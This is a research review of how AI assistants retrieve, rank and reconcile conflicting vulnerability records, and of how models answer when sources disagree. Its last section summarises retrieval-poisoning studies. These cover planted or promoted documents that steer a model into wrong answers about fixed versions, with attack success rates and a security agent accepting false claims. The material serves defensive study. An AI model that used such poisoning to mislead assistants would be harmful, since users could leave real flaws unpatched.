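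Identical headings cause another problem, since many advisories have a section called "Affected versions". *Structure-Aware Semantic Chunking with Title-Chain Prefixes* (2026) describes a knowledge base in which the search software confused chunks with the same heading, so questions about one document returned pieces of another. The paper proposes beginning each chunk with the document's title and the headings above the passage. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that including the surrounding document's context when indexing chunks generally improves searches across a collection.

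### How keyword ranking works

Keyword ranking rewards chunks that contain the same words as the question, especially rare words. The usual method, BM25, calculates a score for each word and adds them up:

- Word score = IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L)]
- IDF = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the chunk, and L is the chunk's length divided by the average chunk length. N is the number of chunks in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The developer sets k₁ and b, often to about 1.5 and 0.75.

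Suppose a collection has 100,000 chunks, of which six contain the CVE ID and 40,000 contain the word "fixed". The IDF is 9.64 for the CVE ID and 0.92 for "fixed". In a chunk of average length that contains each term once, each term's score equals its IDF, so the CVE ID counts about ten times as much as "fixed".

The ID's score rises to 16.1 if the chunk mentions the ID three times, and falls to 6.6 if the chunk mentions it once but is twice the average length. A short database entry that repeats the ID can therefore outrank a long vendor bulletin that mentions it once. A release note that describes the fix without mentioning the ID scores zero for the ID.

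Even an exact match depends on how the software separates words. If it splits text only at spaces, "CVE-2026-8926" and "CVE-2026-8926," are different words because of the comma. If it also splits at hyphens, all other CVEs from 2026 become partial matches.

### How embedding ranking works

Embedding ranking compares meanings. A model converts each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does this for the whole collection in advance. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector q, and the software compares q with each chunk's vector d:

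- Cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The chunks with the highest values become the top k. This method can find curl's advisory for someone who asks about "curl sending my password to the wrong site" without knowing the CVE ID.

Embedding search works less well when the important difference is a few digits. Zhou and colleagues note that records with adjacent CVE IDs often have similar text, which makes them easy to confuse. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that embeddings can miss passages containing the exact words of a query, even when BM25, a keyword search method, finds them. BM25 did much worse on abstract queries, so neither method can fully replace the other.

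*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested whether embeddings capture the size of a number. Each of its 1,000 questions had two possible answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", for example, the right answer gave a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models, the right answer's embedding was closer to the question's only 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. The result was 51.5% for numbers with one decimal place, such as 8.3, and exactly 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

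These were financial sentences, and version numbers follow different rules (8.14 is newer than 8.9). But checking an affected range also means deciding which of two numbers is higher. An embedding search is therefore unlikely to rank a record higher for having a range that covers the user's version.

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, tested assistants on documentation for several releases of Node.js and other projects. On 20 questions about specific versions, an assistant that read the five chunks most similar to the question answered 55% correctly. It often received nearly identical passages about other releases. Their system, which first limits the search to the version in the question, answered all 20 correctly. That filter would need changes to work on advisories, because an advisory covers a range of versions and may never mention the user's own.

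### Combining the two methods

Many systems add the keyword and embedding scores together. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rescale the BM25 scores so that both run from 0 to 1, then calculate:

- Combined score = α × keyword score + (1 − α) × embedding score

In one version, a chunk gets an extra point if it contains the CVE ID from the question, which is enough to lift it to the top. The tests of each method used 466 true-or-false statements about CVEs, a small model (Llama-3-8B), and three retrieved chunks by default.

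| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 59.2% |
| Chunks ranked by embeddings | 57.6% |
| Chunks ranked by the combined score | 62.5% |
| The same, with the extra point for a matching CVE ID | 72.7% |
| Context prepared by hand | 82.8% |

Without documents, the model answered "false" every time, so the embedding search did slightly worse than always answering "false". The exact ID match helped more than combining the two rankings. A newer model would probably score higher throughout, but it still couldn't read a record the search left out.

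In Zhou and colleagues' test, a basic search retrieved text supporting only 1% of the claims in the correct answers. Their system raised this to 46%, still less than half, by storing the CVE ID with each document and giving BM25 keyword ranking three-quarters of the weight.

How well a search works also depends on who wrote the text used as the query. *HackerSignal* (2026) used 1,990 security texts as queries and searched for the matching CVE among 340,000 records. BM25 ranked the right record first for 59.5% of them, and BM25 combined with embeddings did so for 67.9%. The combined method's mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right record always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) was 0.95 for GitHub advisories but only 0.29 for entries in an archive of exploits. GitHub advisories may be easy to match partly because many share their wording with the CVE record.

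### Finding the flaw but missing the fix

A search can find the right flaw but miss the document that announces its fix. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) paired 159 GitHub advisories with the release notes for the versions that fixed the flaws. None of the release notes mentioned the CVE ID. Bacellar mixed these documents with 2,000 synthetic advisories and measured how often the right release note appeared in the top five results.

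| Search method | Question gives the product and CVE ID | Question only describes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 64% | 14% |
| Embeddings from a small model (MiniLM) | 13% | 27% |
| Embeddings from a larger model (E5-large) | 7% | 25% |
| Search for text resembling an AI-written release note | 15% | 15% |
| Follow a stored link from the flaw to its release note | 100% | 97% |

BM25 probably did well on the first kind of question because the release notes name the product. On the second kind, it put the right advisory in the top five 97.5% of the time but usually missed the release note. The question and the advisory both describe an attack, while the release note describes a new version. Asking a language model to write an imaginary release note and searching for similar text didn't help much. When the question gave a CVE ID, the model put it in every imaginary note, which made them resemble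 advisories.

Bacellar's claim that larger embedding models make the problem worse rests on weak evidence. The larger model did worse on the first kind of question, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and the two models scored almost the same on the second kind.

The stored links worked so well partly because Bacellar included only advisories that linked to a release note on GitHub. Many real records have no such link. The distractors also imitated advisories, so the search didn't have to distinguish between dozens of release notes for the same product.

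Missing the release note affected the answers. For 39% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini with an embedding search wrongly stated that no patch existed. Following the stored links reduced this to 16%. In practice, a reviewed GitHub advisory often lists the fixed version, so a missing release note matters most when the advisory's version field is empty or wrong.

### When copies take every place

Several copies of one record can fill the top k search results and push out everything else. In the following example, the library and similarity scores are invented. The vendor has fixed a flaw in version 2.4.3 on its old branch and in 3.0 on its new one, but the NVD lists every version before 3.0 as affected. A user asks whether 2.4.3 is affected, and the assistant reads three documents.

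| Rank | Document | Similarity | Fixed version it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVD entry | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Unreviewed GitHub copy of the NVD entry | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Another website's copy of the NVD entry | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Vendor advisory | 0.84 | 2.4.3 or 3.0 |
| 5 | Linux distributor's notice | 0.78 | A patched build of 2.4.1 |
| 6 | NVD entry for another flaw in the library | 0.75 | 3.1 |

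When k is three, the model receives three copies of the NVD's text and not the vendor advisory, so it will probably answer that 2.4.3 is affected. If the software merges the copies before cutting the list to three, the top three become the NVD entry, the vendor advisory and the distributor's notice, and the model's input then shows that 2.4.3 has the fix. Merging after the cut would leave only one document.

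Merging probably does little harm when the copies really are the same. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested four models on 1,900 questions about fictional events, so that the models couldn't answer from their training. Extra copies of a document, exact or reworded, didn't significantly improve the answers. Adding different kinds of documents, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. None of the documents were meant to contradict one another, so the test doesn't cover conflicting advisories.

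Merging is riskier when two records share a description but differ in a single field. For example, the OSV entry converted from curl's CVE record has the NVD's version range but also a list of releases that correctly omits 8.14.2. Software that compares only descriptions could discard the copy with the better version data. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) proposes a filter that scores how much new information each chunk adds before storing it. For vulnerability records, the filter would have to treat a single changed version number as important new information.

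Another option is to keep every copy but choose a more varied top k. Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR) picks documents one at a time and lowers a document's score if it resembles one already picked. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building assistants, include MMR but use plain similarity by default.

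More variety can also bring in irrelevant documents. In the illustration, suppose MMR weights relevance and novelty equally and has already picked the NVD entry. If the vendor advisory has a similarity of 0.80 to that entry, it scores 0.5 × 0.84 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.02. If the entry for the other flaw has a similarity of only 0.70, it scores 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.025, so MMR picks it second even though it concerns the wrong flaw.

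Brouillette and colleagues found that this kind of diversification made results worse in collections with few duplicates, but helped when there were many duplicates and the question needed several pieces of evidence. They therefore recommend it only when the top k contains fewer distinct documents than the question requires. That rule makes sense when any relevant document is enough, but not when the records disagree. "Which version fixes this?" seems to need only one document, so the rule would leave all three NVD copies in place.

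### Searching the live web

A live web search can find an advisory published this morning, which a stored collection can't. It also adds another ranking that the assistant's developer doesn't control. The search engine selects which pages to return, the assistant then selects which of them to open and which passages to read, and either step can leave out a vendor advisory.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish open searches through engines such as Google and Bing from searches of chosen databases such as the NVD. They warn that both can return outdated information and that outsiders can manipulate search-engine rankings. For example, GitHub's page on the 2024 curl flaw kept the withdrawn 9.1 score for months, so even a search engine with an up-to-date copy of the page would have returned that score.

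Copies can also push other pages down in web search results. For CVE-2026-8926, OSV.dev, Intruder and WatchStack all republish data from the CVE record or the NVD. Their pages display the CVE ID prominently, which suits a search for that ID. curl's own advisory may still rank well because curl is so well known, but a small vendor's PDF could easily rank below several copies of the NVD entry.

### What existing assistants search

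Developers usually choose the database themselves and leave only the choice of passages to a ranking method.

| Assistant or tool | Where it gets vulnerability data | How it selects what the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues' ChatNVD | A stored copy of the NVD | Keyword ranking (TF-IDF) |
| Borah and colleagues' system | Stored CVE records, mostly from 2024 | Keywords, embeddings and CVE ID matching |
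| Zhou and colleagues' system | Stored data from the CVE List and the NVD | Keywords and embeddings |
| cyanheads' tool server | The NVD, queried on request | CVE ID, keywords or product name |
| ProveRAG | The NVD, a catalogue of weakness types and the pages that the NVD links to | A fixed order, with the model judging whether each page is relevant |

*ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of these systems designed to read vendor advisories, which it finds through the NVD's links. To imitate a human analyst, it summarises the NVD entry, then the matching page in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general weakness types, and then each linked page. A model writes the answer from these summaries.

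They compared this with an ordinary search that passed the ten most similar chunks of text to the model, using 482 critical CVEs from 2024. With only the NVD and CWE as sources, the ordinary search led to correct mitigation advice for 54% of the CVEs. Adding the linked pages reduced this to 47%, perhaps because less useful passages took some of the ten places. Summarising each page separately raised it to 79% with the same sources.

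This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring crowding-out in a vulnerability assistant, but the percentages call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the answers. General advice from CWE could also count as a correct mitigation even if the answer didn't give the fixed version.

ChatNVD's reported accuracy of over 92% with the same model is even weaker evidence about retrieval. The researchers put the full NVD record in the prompt, so the model didn't have to find it. They asked about publication dates, descriptions and scores, but not about affected or fixed versions. They also took the correct answers from the NVD, so an answer that repeated an NVD error would have counted as correct.

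## What does the model do when the records it reads disagree?

When two documents conflict, language models often give one answer without mentioning the other. Which answer they give can depend on who published each document, how many copies of it there are, and the documents' order and dates. This evidence comes from other subjects. No published study seems to have given a model conflicting NVD, vendor, GitHub and OSV records of the same flaw and measured its answers.

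### The nearest tests on security data

Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing how models handle conflicting records, using pairs of old and revised CVE records. They asked models what had changed in a CVE and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for correctness. Without documents, five models scored between 0.29 and 0.36. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 with the researchers' improved search. Two smaller models, which the researchers had also trained to prefer the revised text, scored 0.83 and 0.88.

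Most of the gain therefore came from finding the right record. The paper's introduction reports that correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.76, but the results table gives those figures for faithfulness, which measures how much of an answer the retrieved text supports. The study mainly covers conflicts between a current record and what a model learned from an older one, and doesn't test conflicts between two current records from different databases.

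*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models on security tasks by likely cause. For general-purpose models, it attributes 25.4% of cases to conflicting reports, 17.5% to conflicts between old and recent evidence, and only 2.7% to differences between rating systems, such as CVSS and a vendor's own scale.

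One case in the study is the 2021 wave of attacks on Microsoft Exchange. Some advisories described the patches as a full remedy, while others warned that attackers' hidden access tools remained after patching. Both can be true, because a patch closes the way in but doesn't remove an intruder already inside. A system using a Qwen model overestimated the protection the patches provided. The study classifies failures, so it can't show how often the model would have answered correctly without the conflicting report.

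The remaining experiments use general web questions, fictional people and organisations, and tasks such as shopping. They suggest what an assistant might do with vulnerability records, but their percentages may not apply to those records.

### Why the reason for a conflict matters

The right response to a conflict depends on why the documents disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions, each with a set of retrieved web pages. Language specialists labeled how the pages in each set relate to one another, and each label has an expected response. The last column below adds an equivalent from vulnerability records.

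| Relation between the pages | Questions | Expected response | Equivalent in vulnerability records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | One direct answer | Two records give the same fixed version |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers | A project and a distributor give different fixed versions for their own builds |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | Two analysts choose different severity metrics |
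| Outdated information | 62 | Give the current answer | One record still has a withdrawn score |
| Misinformation | 5 | Give the correct answer and disregard the wrong one | One record lists a release as fixed that still has the flaw |

Answers are complementary if one person could reasonably accept all of them, as with a project's fixed version and a distributor's backport. The claims that LibTIFF 4.0.10 contains a fix and that it doesn't are not complementary, because they contradict each other.

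"Misinformation" includes honest mistakes. In one of the benchmark's examples, a page gives a television season's release date as 30 May 2017, which was the date of its last episode. When a vulnerability record lists the wrong fixed version, it is usually this kind of error.

Cattan and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, one of them in two modes. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded as expected to between 59% and 68% of the questions. Where a question had a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of the responses included it, but some also presented an outdated figure as a serious alternative.

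When the researchers told the models which kind of conflict the records contained, the share of suitable responses rose to between 88% and 91%. The models could write a suitable answer but often failed to recognise which kind of answer the question needed. When asked to identify the kind of conflict themselves, they were right 53% to 65% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses, and its grades matched human judgement on 89% of a sample of 100.

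### Applying this to severity, versions and dates

Severity is often a matter of judgement, so an assistant should normally report the scores and who assigned them. Models handled conflicts of opinion worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the mode that reasons before answering, responded suitably to only 36% of these questions, compared with 74% to 83% for other kinds of conflict. In its unsuitable answers, it gave only one view or strongly favoured one.

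This group of benchmark questions includes obvious debates, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil. A CVSS score looks more like a measurement, so a model may be even less likely to treat it as an opinion. A user could then read "9.1, Critical" without learning that the maintainers rated the flaw Low.

A version boundary is usually a matter of fact. If two records give different boundaries for the same build, at least one is wrong, and a compromise between them would be wrong too. CONFLICTS has only five such questions, too few to show how well models handle them. Its annotators could also work out the correct answer from the search results, but two advisories may contain nothing that shows which is wrong.

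When a distributor backports a fix, both records are correct, but for different packages. If an assistant leaves out the name of the package or distributor, the two records appear to contradict each other. Gemini handled complementary information fairly well in CONFLICTS, where 83% of its responses were suitable. Its most common error was giving only one of several right answers.

When a record has been revised, the model must go by the date of the disputed field rather than the date of the whole record. GitHub's advisory for the 2024 curl flaw still had CISA's withdrawn 9.1 score after a later update, so choosing the most recently modified record could produce an outdated score.

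That flaw involved several of these conflicts. Analysts rated its severity differently, some records were out of date, and the maintainers recommended a later release than the one that fixed it. CONFLICTS gives each question a single label, but a full answer about this flaw would need a different treatment for almost every field.

### Several kinds of conflict in one question

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested mixtures of this sort. Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 ambiguous questions. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" may be about the basketball player (1963) or a professor of the same name (1956). Each question comes with five or six documents on average. One to three documents support each valid answer, up to two give a false answer, and up to two are irrelevant.

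A response counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one. For the Jordan question, it must give both 1963 and 1956 and leave out the false date, 1998. This resembles a question about a library with both a project release and a distributor's build, where one retrieved record also contains a mistake.

The researchers compared the usual method, which puts all the documents in one prompt, with one they call MADAM-RAG. MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy summarises the answers and the reasons for them. The copies that read the documents can then revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

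| Model | All documents in one prompt | One copy of the model per document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The scores are low partly because a response that gives two of three valid answers scores nothing. The new method helped, but Llama gave just nine more correct responses out of 500.

Wang and colleagues also tested 200 questions with two valid answers and no false documents. They gave one answer a single supporting document and raised the number supporting the other from one to three. Performance with the usual method fell by up to 8%, because the model became more likely to drop the answer with less support. A model could likewise drop a distributor's notice when several documents repeat the upstream fixed version, even though all of them are correct.

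False documents hurt performance much more. When the researchers started with one document for each of two valid answers and added up to three false ones, performance with the usual method fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also got worse, but it still performed better than the usual method. A separate copy of the model reads each document, but the copies have no independent way to check whether a plausible number is correct.

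A model's own knowledge does not reliably protect it from false context either. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on questions it could answer correctly without any context. When given false context, the model got only 8.2% of them right.

### Do newer models handle conflicts better?

Nobody seems to have repeated the full CONFLICTS or RAMDocs tests on the strongest models of late 2026. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It assembles 5,781 examples from ten older datasets, including CONFLICTS and the source of RAMDocs' questions, and tests seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

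| Kind of conflict | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new information | 68.0% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| False information | 61.5% | 54.6% | 38.6% |
| Faulty reasoning in one of the documents | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.4% |

*(Each figure is the share of correct answers.)*

The result for old and new information is the most relevant to revised records. Even GPT-5 got almost a third of those examples wrong, although many had an explicit date on each statement. A CVE record with one modification date for all its fields gives a model less information about when each value changed.

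Some of the errors occur because the questions are difficult, as well as because the documents conflict. The reasoning examples include medical diagnoses and logic puzzles, and some of the false documents contain convincing references to experiments. Comparing two version numbers could be easier. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model from 2025 resolves conflicts reliably, and later models need to be tested separately.

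### When the model leaves out the other answer

A wrong choice is easier to catch if the assistant mentions the conflicting record. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes tests with two contradictory statements hidden in a longer text. When the text was about 1,000 words long, the models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. At about 25,000 words, some models more often missed both.

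The prompt asked for only a person's full name, which discouraged any explanation. When the researchers removed that instruction in some of the tests, the models reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority of them. "Which version fixes this CVE?" also seems to call for a single value, so an assistant may be especially likely to answer with one version number.

Models rarely decline to choose, even when they have no basis for a choice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables with different facts about the same fictional entity, such as a person or organisation. The options included "Can't be answered", which was correct when the tables had no sources. Ten of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 30%. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, found that special training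 made models much better at refusing when the documents couldn't support an answer.

### How the publisher affects the choice

Schuster and colleagues used the same fictional facts to measure the effect of a source's name. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each answer without sources, then added sources and measured the change. They also swapped the order of the tables to cancel out any preference for the first one. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

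The NVD is a government database, while an open-source maintainer may publish an advisory on a personal website. If models also favour institutions when reading vulnerability records, they could choose the NVD's affected range over a better one from the person who wrote the fix. But the fictional sources had no special expertise in the facts they gave. A model may have learned that the curl project is an authority on curl, and nobody seems to have tested whether that outweighs its preference for institutions.

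*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on how models choose sources. The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests to find products, hotels or academic papers. The models searched the web and chose from the results. The researchers showed each list repeatedly so that each item appeared in every position, and compared items that met the same requirements.

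Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas. The preference could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of the two. These are the median rates at which the models chose the worse item:

| Where the items came from | Worse item chosen |
|---|---|
| Worse item from a favoured site, better item from an avoided one | 68% |
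| Both from neutral sites | 19% |
| Worse item from an avoided site, better item from a favoured one | 2% |

Changing only the source label on an item also changed how often the models selected it. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger source preferences than older ones. These results make it harder to dismiss source preference as a weakness of old models, although choosing a hotel is different from deciding which of two facts is true.

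Models seem to rely more on the source when information is missing. Song and colleagues found that this reliance fell when they supplied details that an item's description had left out. Vulnerability records often lack a severity score, a fixed version or the first affected version, which may leave a model with little to judge by except the publisher's name.

Telling a model to ignore the source only partly works. In Song and colleagues' tests, a prompt that warned against preconceptions reduced the preference. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that simple instructions often failed to overcome source preferences, which sometimes completely outweighed the content.

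### Copies, order and dates

Repetition can overturn a preference for an official source. Schuster and colleagues first showed models a government table and a conflicting table from a social media user, then added a second table that agreed with the user's. The models' preferences shifted towards the user's answer by an average of 34 points when the extra table came from a different user, and by 30 points when it was an exact copy from the same user, even though the copy added no evidence.

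The shift was only about 6 points when the researchers named both users above a single table. The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to how many people supported it. If a model reads an NVD entry along with two copies of it, the government source and the repetition could both lead the model to choose the NVD's answer over a vendor's single advisory.

Other tests suggest that the effect of copies varies. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), repetition had less influence when the model already had one document on each side. In the tests described earlier, Ross and colleagues found that copies made no significant difference when the documents agreed. Copies therefore seem to matter most when a dispute is otherwise one-sided or the model has little other evidence. None of these tests used version numbers from advisories.

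The order in which a model reads documents can also affect its answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, models were less likely to change their answer when the evidence supporting it came first. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each document contributed to summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about different people or things with the same name, the first document contributed 69% of the total. Those questions averaged about three documents, so equal contributions would be about a third each. The retriever's ranking can therefore affect the answer by determining both which records the model receives and which it reads first.

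Dates can also change what a model ranks first. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. The average date of the top ten moved forward by up to 4.78 years, and one passage moved by 95 places. When two passages were equally relevant, adding dates reversed a model's preference in up to 25% of cases on average. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. A preference for recent text helps when a newer record corrects an earlier mistake, but it would also favor an unchanged copy with a new date.

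### Two fixed versions and four possible answers

Suppose a project fixes a flaw in version 5.4.0 of its library. A Linux distributor copies the fix into its build 5.2.0-3 and keeps it in all later builds, including 5.3.1-1. The project's advisory gives 5.4.0 as the fixed version, and the distributor's notice gives 5.2.0-3. The assistant retrieves both. A user asks, "I have version 5.3.1. Am I affected?"

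The question doesn't specify who built the copy of 5.3.1, and the answer depends on that. The project's own build has the flaw, but the distributor's doesn't.

| What the assistant does | User with the project's 5.3.1 (vulnerable) | User with the distributor's 5.3.1-1 (patched) |
|---|---|---|
| Silently picks 5.4.0 | Correctly updates | Gets a false alarm |
| Silently picks 5.2.0-3 | Wrongly believes the software is safe | Correctly leaves it alone |
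| Merges the two into "5.2.0 to 5.4.0 is affected" | Updates, though the stated range is wrong | Gets a false alarm |
| Reports both and names the package each applies to | Can work out that an update is necessary | Can work out that the build has the fix |
| Asks which package is installed | Gets the right answer after replying | Gets the right answer after replying |

**Picking one silently** gives one user the right answer and the other a wrong one, and neither can tell from the answer that the model chose. Picking 5.2.0-3 does the most harm, because the user with the project's release remains exposed and has no reason to keep looking. Picking 5.4.0 is less serious, but the false alarm may lead the other user to replace a patched package with one installed by hand, which the distributor's automatic updates will no longer cover.

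**Merging** produces a range that neither publisher gave. It happens to give the vulnerable user good advice, but it also implies that 5.1 is safe when neither publisher had fixed that version. One response in the television example from CONFLICTS made this kind of mistake. It stated that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, inventing a distinction to fit both dates.

**Reporting both** version numbers works if the assistant states which package each one applies to. "Sources give 5.2.0-3 or 5.4.0" is accurate, but someone running 5.3.1 can't tell which number applies to them, and a busy administrator may choose whichever one avoids an update.

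**Asking** users where their copy came from gives the clearest result but takes one more exchange. Some users won't know, and an automated process may have nobody to ask. An assistant with access to the machine could check the installed package instead.

However, if both records describe the project's own release, one of the fixed versions is wrong, and the user's answer won't show which. The assistant would need to test 5.3.1 or examine its code to find out.

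## Can an attacker make one divergent record decide the answer?

An attacker can probably make one divergent record decide the answer if the flaw is new, few pages describe it, and the assistant searches the open web. The evidence is indirect. Experiments have repeatedly shown that one planted false document can change a model's answer, and a commercial network in China has gotten its pages into real assistants' answers on a large scale. But nobody seems to have tested whether an attacker can do this by promoting a genuine vulnerability record, or to have reported a real case.

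### Promoting a record instead of forging one

The attacker in this scenario wants people to leave a flaw unpatched. A genuine record already understates the severity or the range of affected versions, or lists a version as fixed when it still has the flaw. The attacker only makes that record, or pages that repeat it, easier to find than more accurate records.

An attacker could have used the LibTIFF flaw CVE-2018-19210 for this purpose. Its public record listed version 4.0.10 as fixed, although that release was still vulnerable. A web page could have cited that record accurately, and anyone who acted on the page's information would have stayed exposed. The attacker needs to know which record is wrong, but someone with a working exploit can find out by running it against the release listed as fixed.

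| | Planting a false document | Promoting a genuine record |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Any answer the attacker likes | Only values that some record already contains |
| Wording | The attacker can write it to persuade a model | Mostly the publisher's own |
| What a fact-checker finds | A claim with no real source | An accurate account of a real record |
| What ends the attack | Someone removes or refutes the document | The publisher corrects the record and the copies change too |

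Proposing an edit to a public database such as GitHub's would be a different attack, because it changes the record itself.

The promoter could be a legitimate company that draws attention to the lower of two genuine severity scores for its own product and regards this as ordinary marketing. A page that quotes only one of the two records is selective, but nothing in it is false.

### The two conditions for success

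Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must place it in the top k (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The chance of success is therefore:

- P(success) = P(record enters the top k) × P(model follows it, once it is there)

Their comparison of different kinds of planted text shows why one condition isn't enough. For each of 100 questions, they added five texts to a collection of 2.7 million passages, and the model read the top five results.

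| Planted texts | Share of the top five they filled | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to retrieve, but with no answer in them | 100% | 3% |
| Optimised to control the model's answer, but not to be retrieved | 0% | 2% |
| A plain false account, with no help for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| A false account that is also easy to retrieve | 96% | 97% |

A genuine record has the advantages of containing the CVE ID, which helps with keyword ranking, and coming from a publisher that the model may recognise. It also reaches some assistants without promotion, so the attacker causes only the additional wrong answers. Suppose a model follows a wrong record half the times it reads one. If promotion raises the record's chance of entering the top k from 30% to 60%, wrong answers rise from 15% to 30%, and half of those would have happened anyway.

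Many studies cover only the second condition. *SAGEO Arena (2026)* points out that research on visibility in AI answers usually starts with the document already in the model's context, without testing whether a search would find it.

### How much can one document do?

The 97% result is a poor guide to what a single record can do, because five planted texts can fill all of the top five results. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, so that clean ones also reached the model, the attack's success rate fell.

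*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows the attacker one planted text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with smaller models. It also tests AuthChain, the method from *One Shot Dominance* (2025) that adds supporting evidence and signs of authority to the false claim. All results below are for the Natural Questions benchmark.

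| Method | What the single text contains | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | A false account | 52–69% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG | A claim that the correct answer is out of date | 85–97% | 47–77% |
| AuthChain | Evidence and signs of authority | Not tested | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | An invented story of how the answer changed | Not tested | 86–91% |

*(Each range covers four models, and for CorruptRAG two versions of the attack.)*

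The most successful texts argue against the correct answer, which an ordinary NVD entry doesn't do. The PoisonedRAG row is therefore the closest match for a promoted record, but it isn't an estimate of that record's effect. Its texts were written to mislead a model, which could make them more effective than a genuine record. On the other hand, a genuine record has a real publisher, and a model is less likely to know the fixed version of an obscure library than the answer to a general-knowledge question.

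Lu and colleagues' collection for this benchmark had at most 127 clean passages, so a planted text could easily reach the top five. Their results suggest that a document needn't rank first to change the answer. A PoisonedRAG text ranked first for 90% of questions and a ToxicRAG text for only 47%, yet ToxicRAG changed far more answers. These percentages include texts planted for other questions, so they only roughly measure each attack's prominence.

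### Tests on security information

Park, Choi and Nam (2026) ran the closest test to this topic in *Poisoned Playbooks*. They built an AI agent that searches 8,651 security write-ups for help in exploiting flaws, then gave it planted write-ups containing a false technical claim, such as a protection that doesn't exist. Each planted write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write. If the agent relied on the claim, it might dismiss a real vulnerability or pursue an attack that couldn't work.

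They tried this on 11 real CVEs with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent rejected the false claims about three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell. The other eight CVEs were newer than the model's training data, and the agent accepted the false claims about seven of them. It rejected the claim about the eighth, a flaw in the database software Redis, because it had enough knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts. An earlier model had accepted the Redis claim.

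Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can check. It rejects a claim that the code in front of it contradicts, and sometimes one that conflicts with what it learned in training. When it can't check a claim against either, it tends to accept it. They assigned the CVEs to these categories partly according to whether the agent accepted the claim, so the CVE results illustrate the explanation more than they test it. The explanation is plausible, and it would also apply to a claim about which version fixes a vulnerability. An assistant that can't inspect the code or run an exploit has no direct way to tell whether 4.0.10 contains a fix.

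The agent had little or no competing evidence about the newer flaws, and in some other tests the team deliberately withheld the correct write-ups. A promoted record, by contrast, has at least one better competing record. The attacker succeeds only if that better record is missing from the top k results or the model does not choose it.

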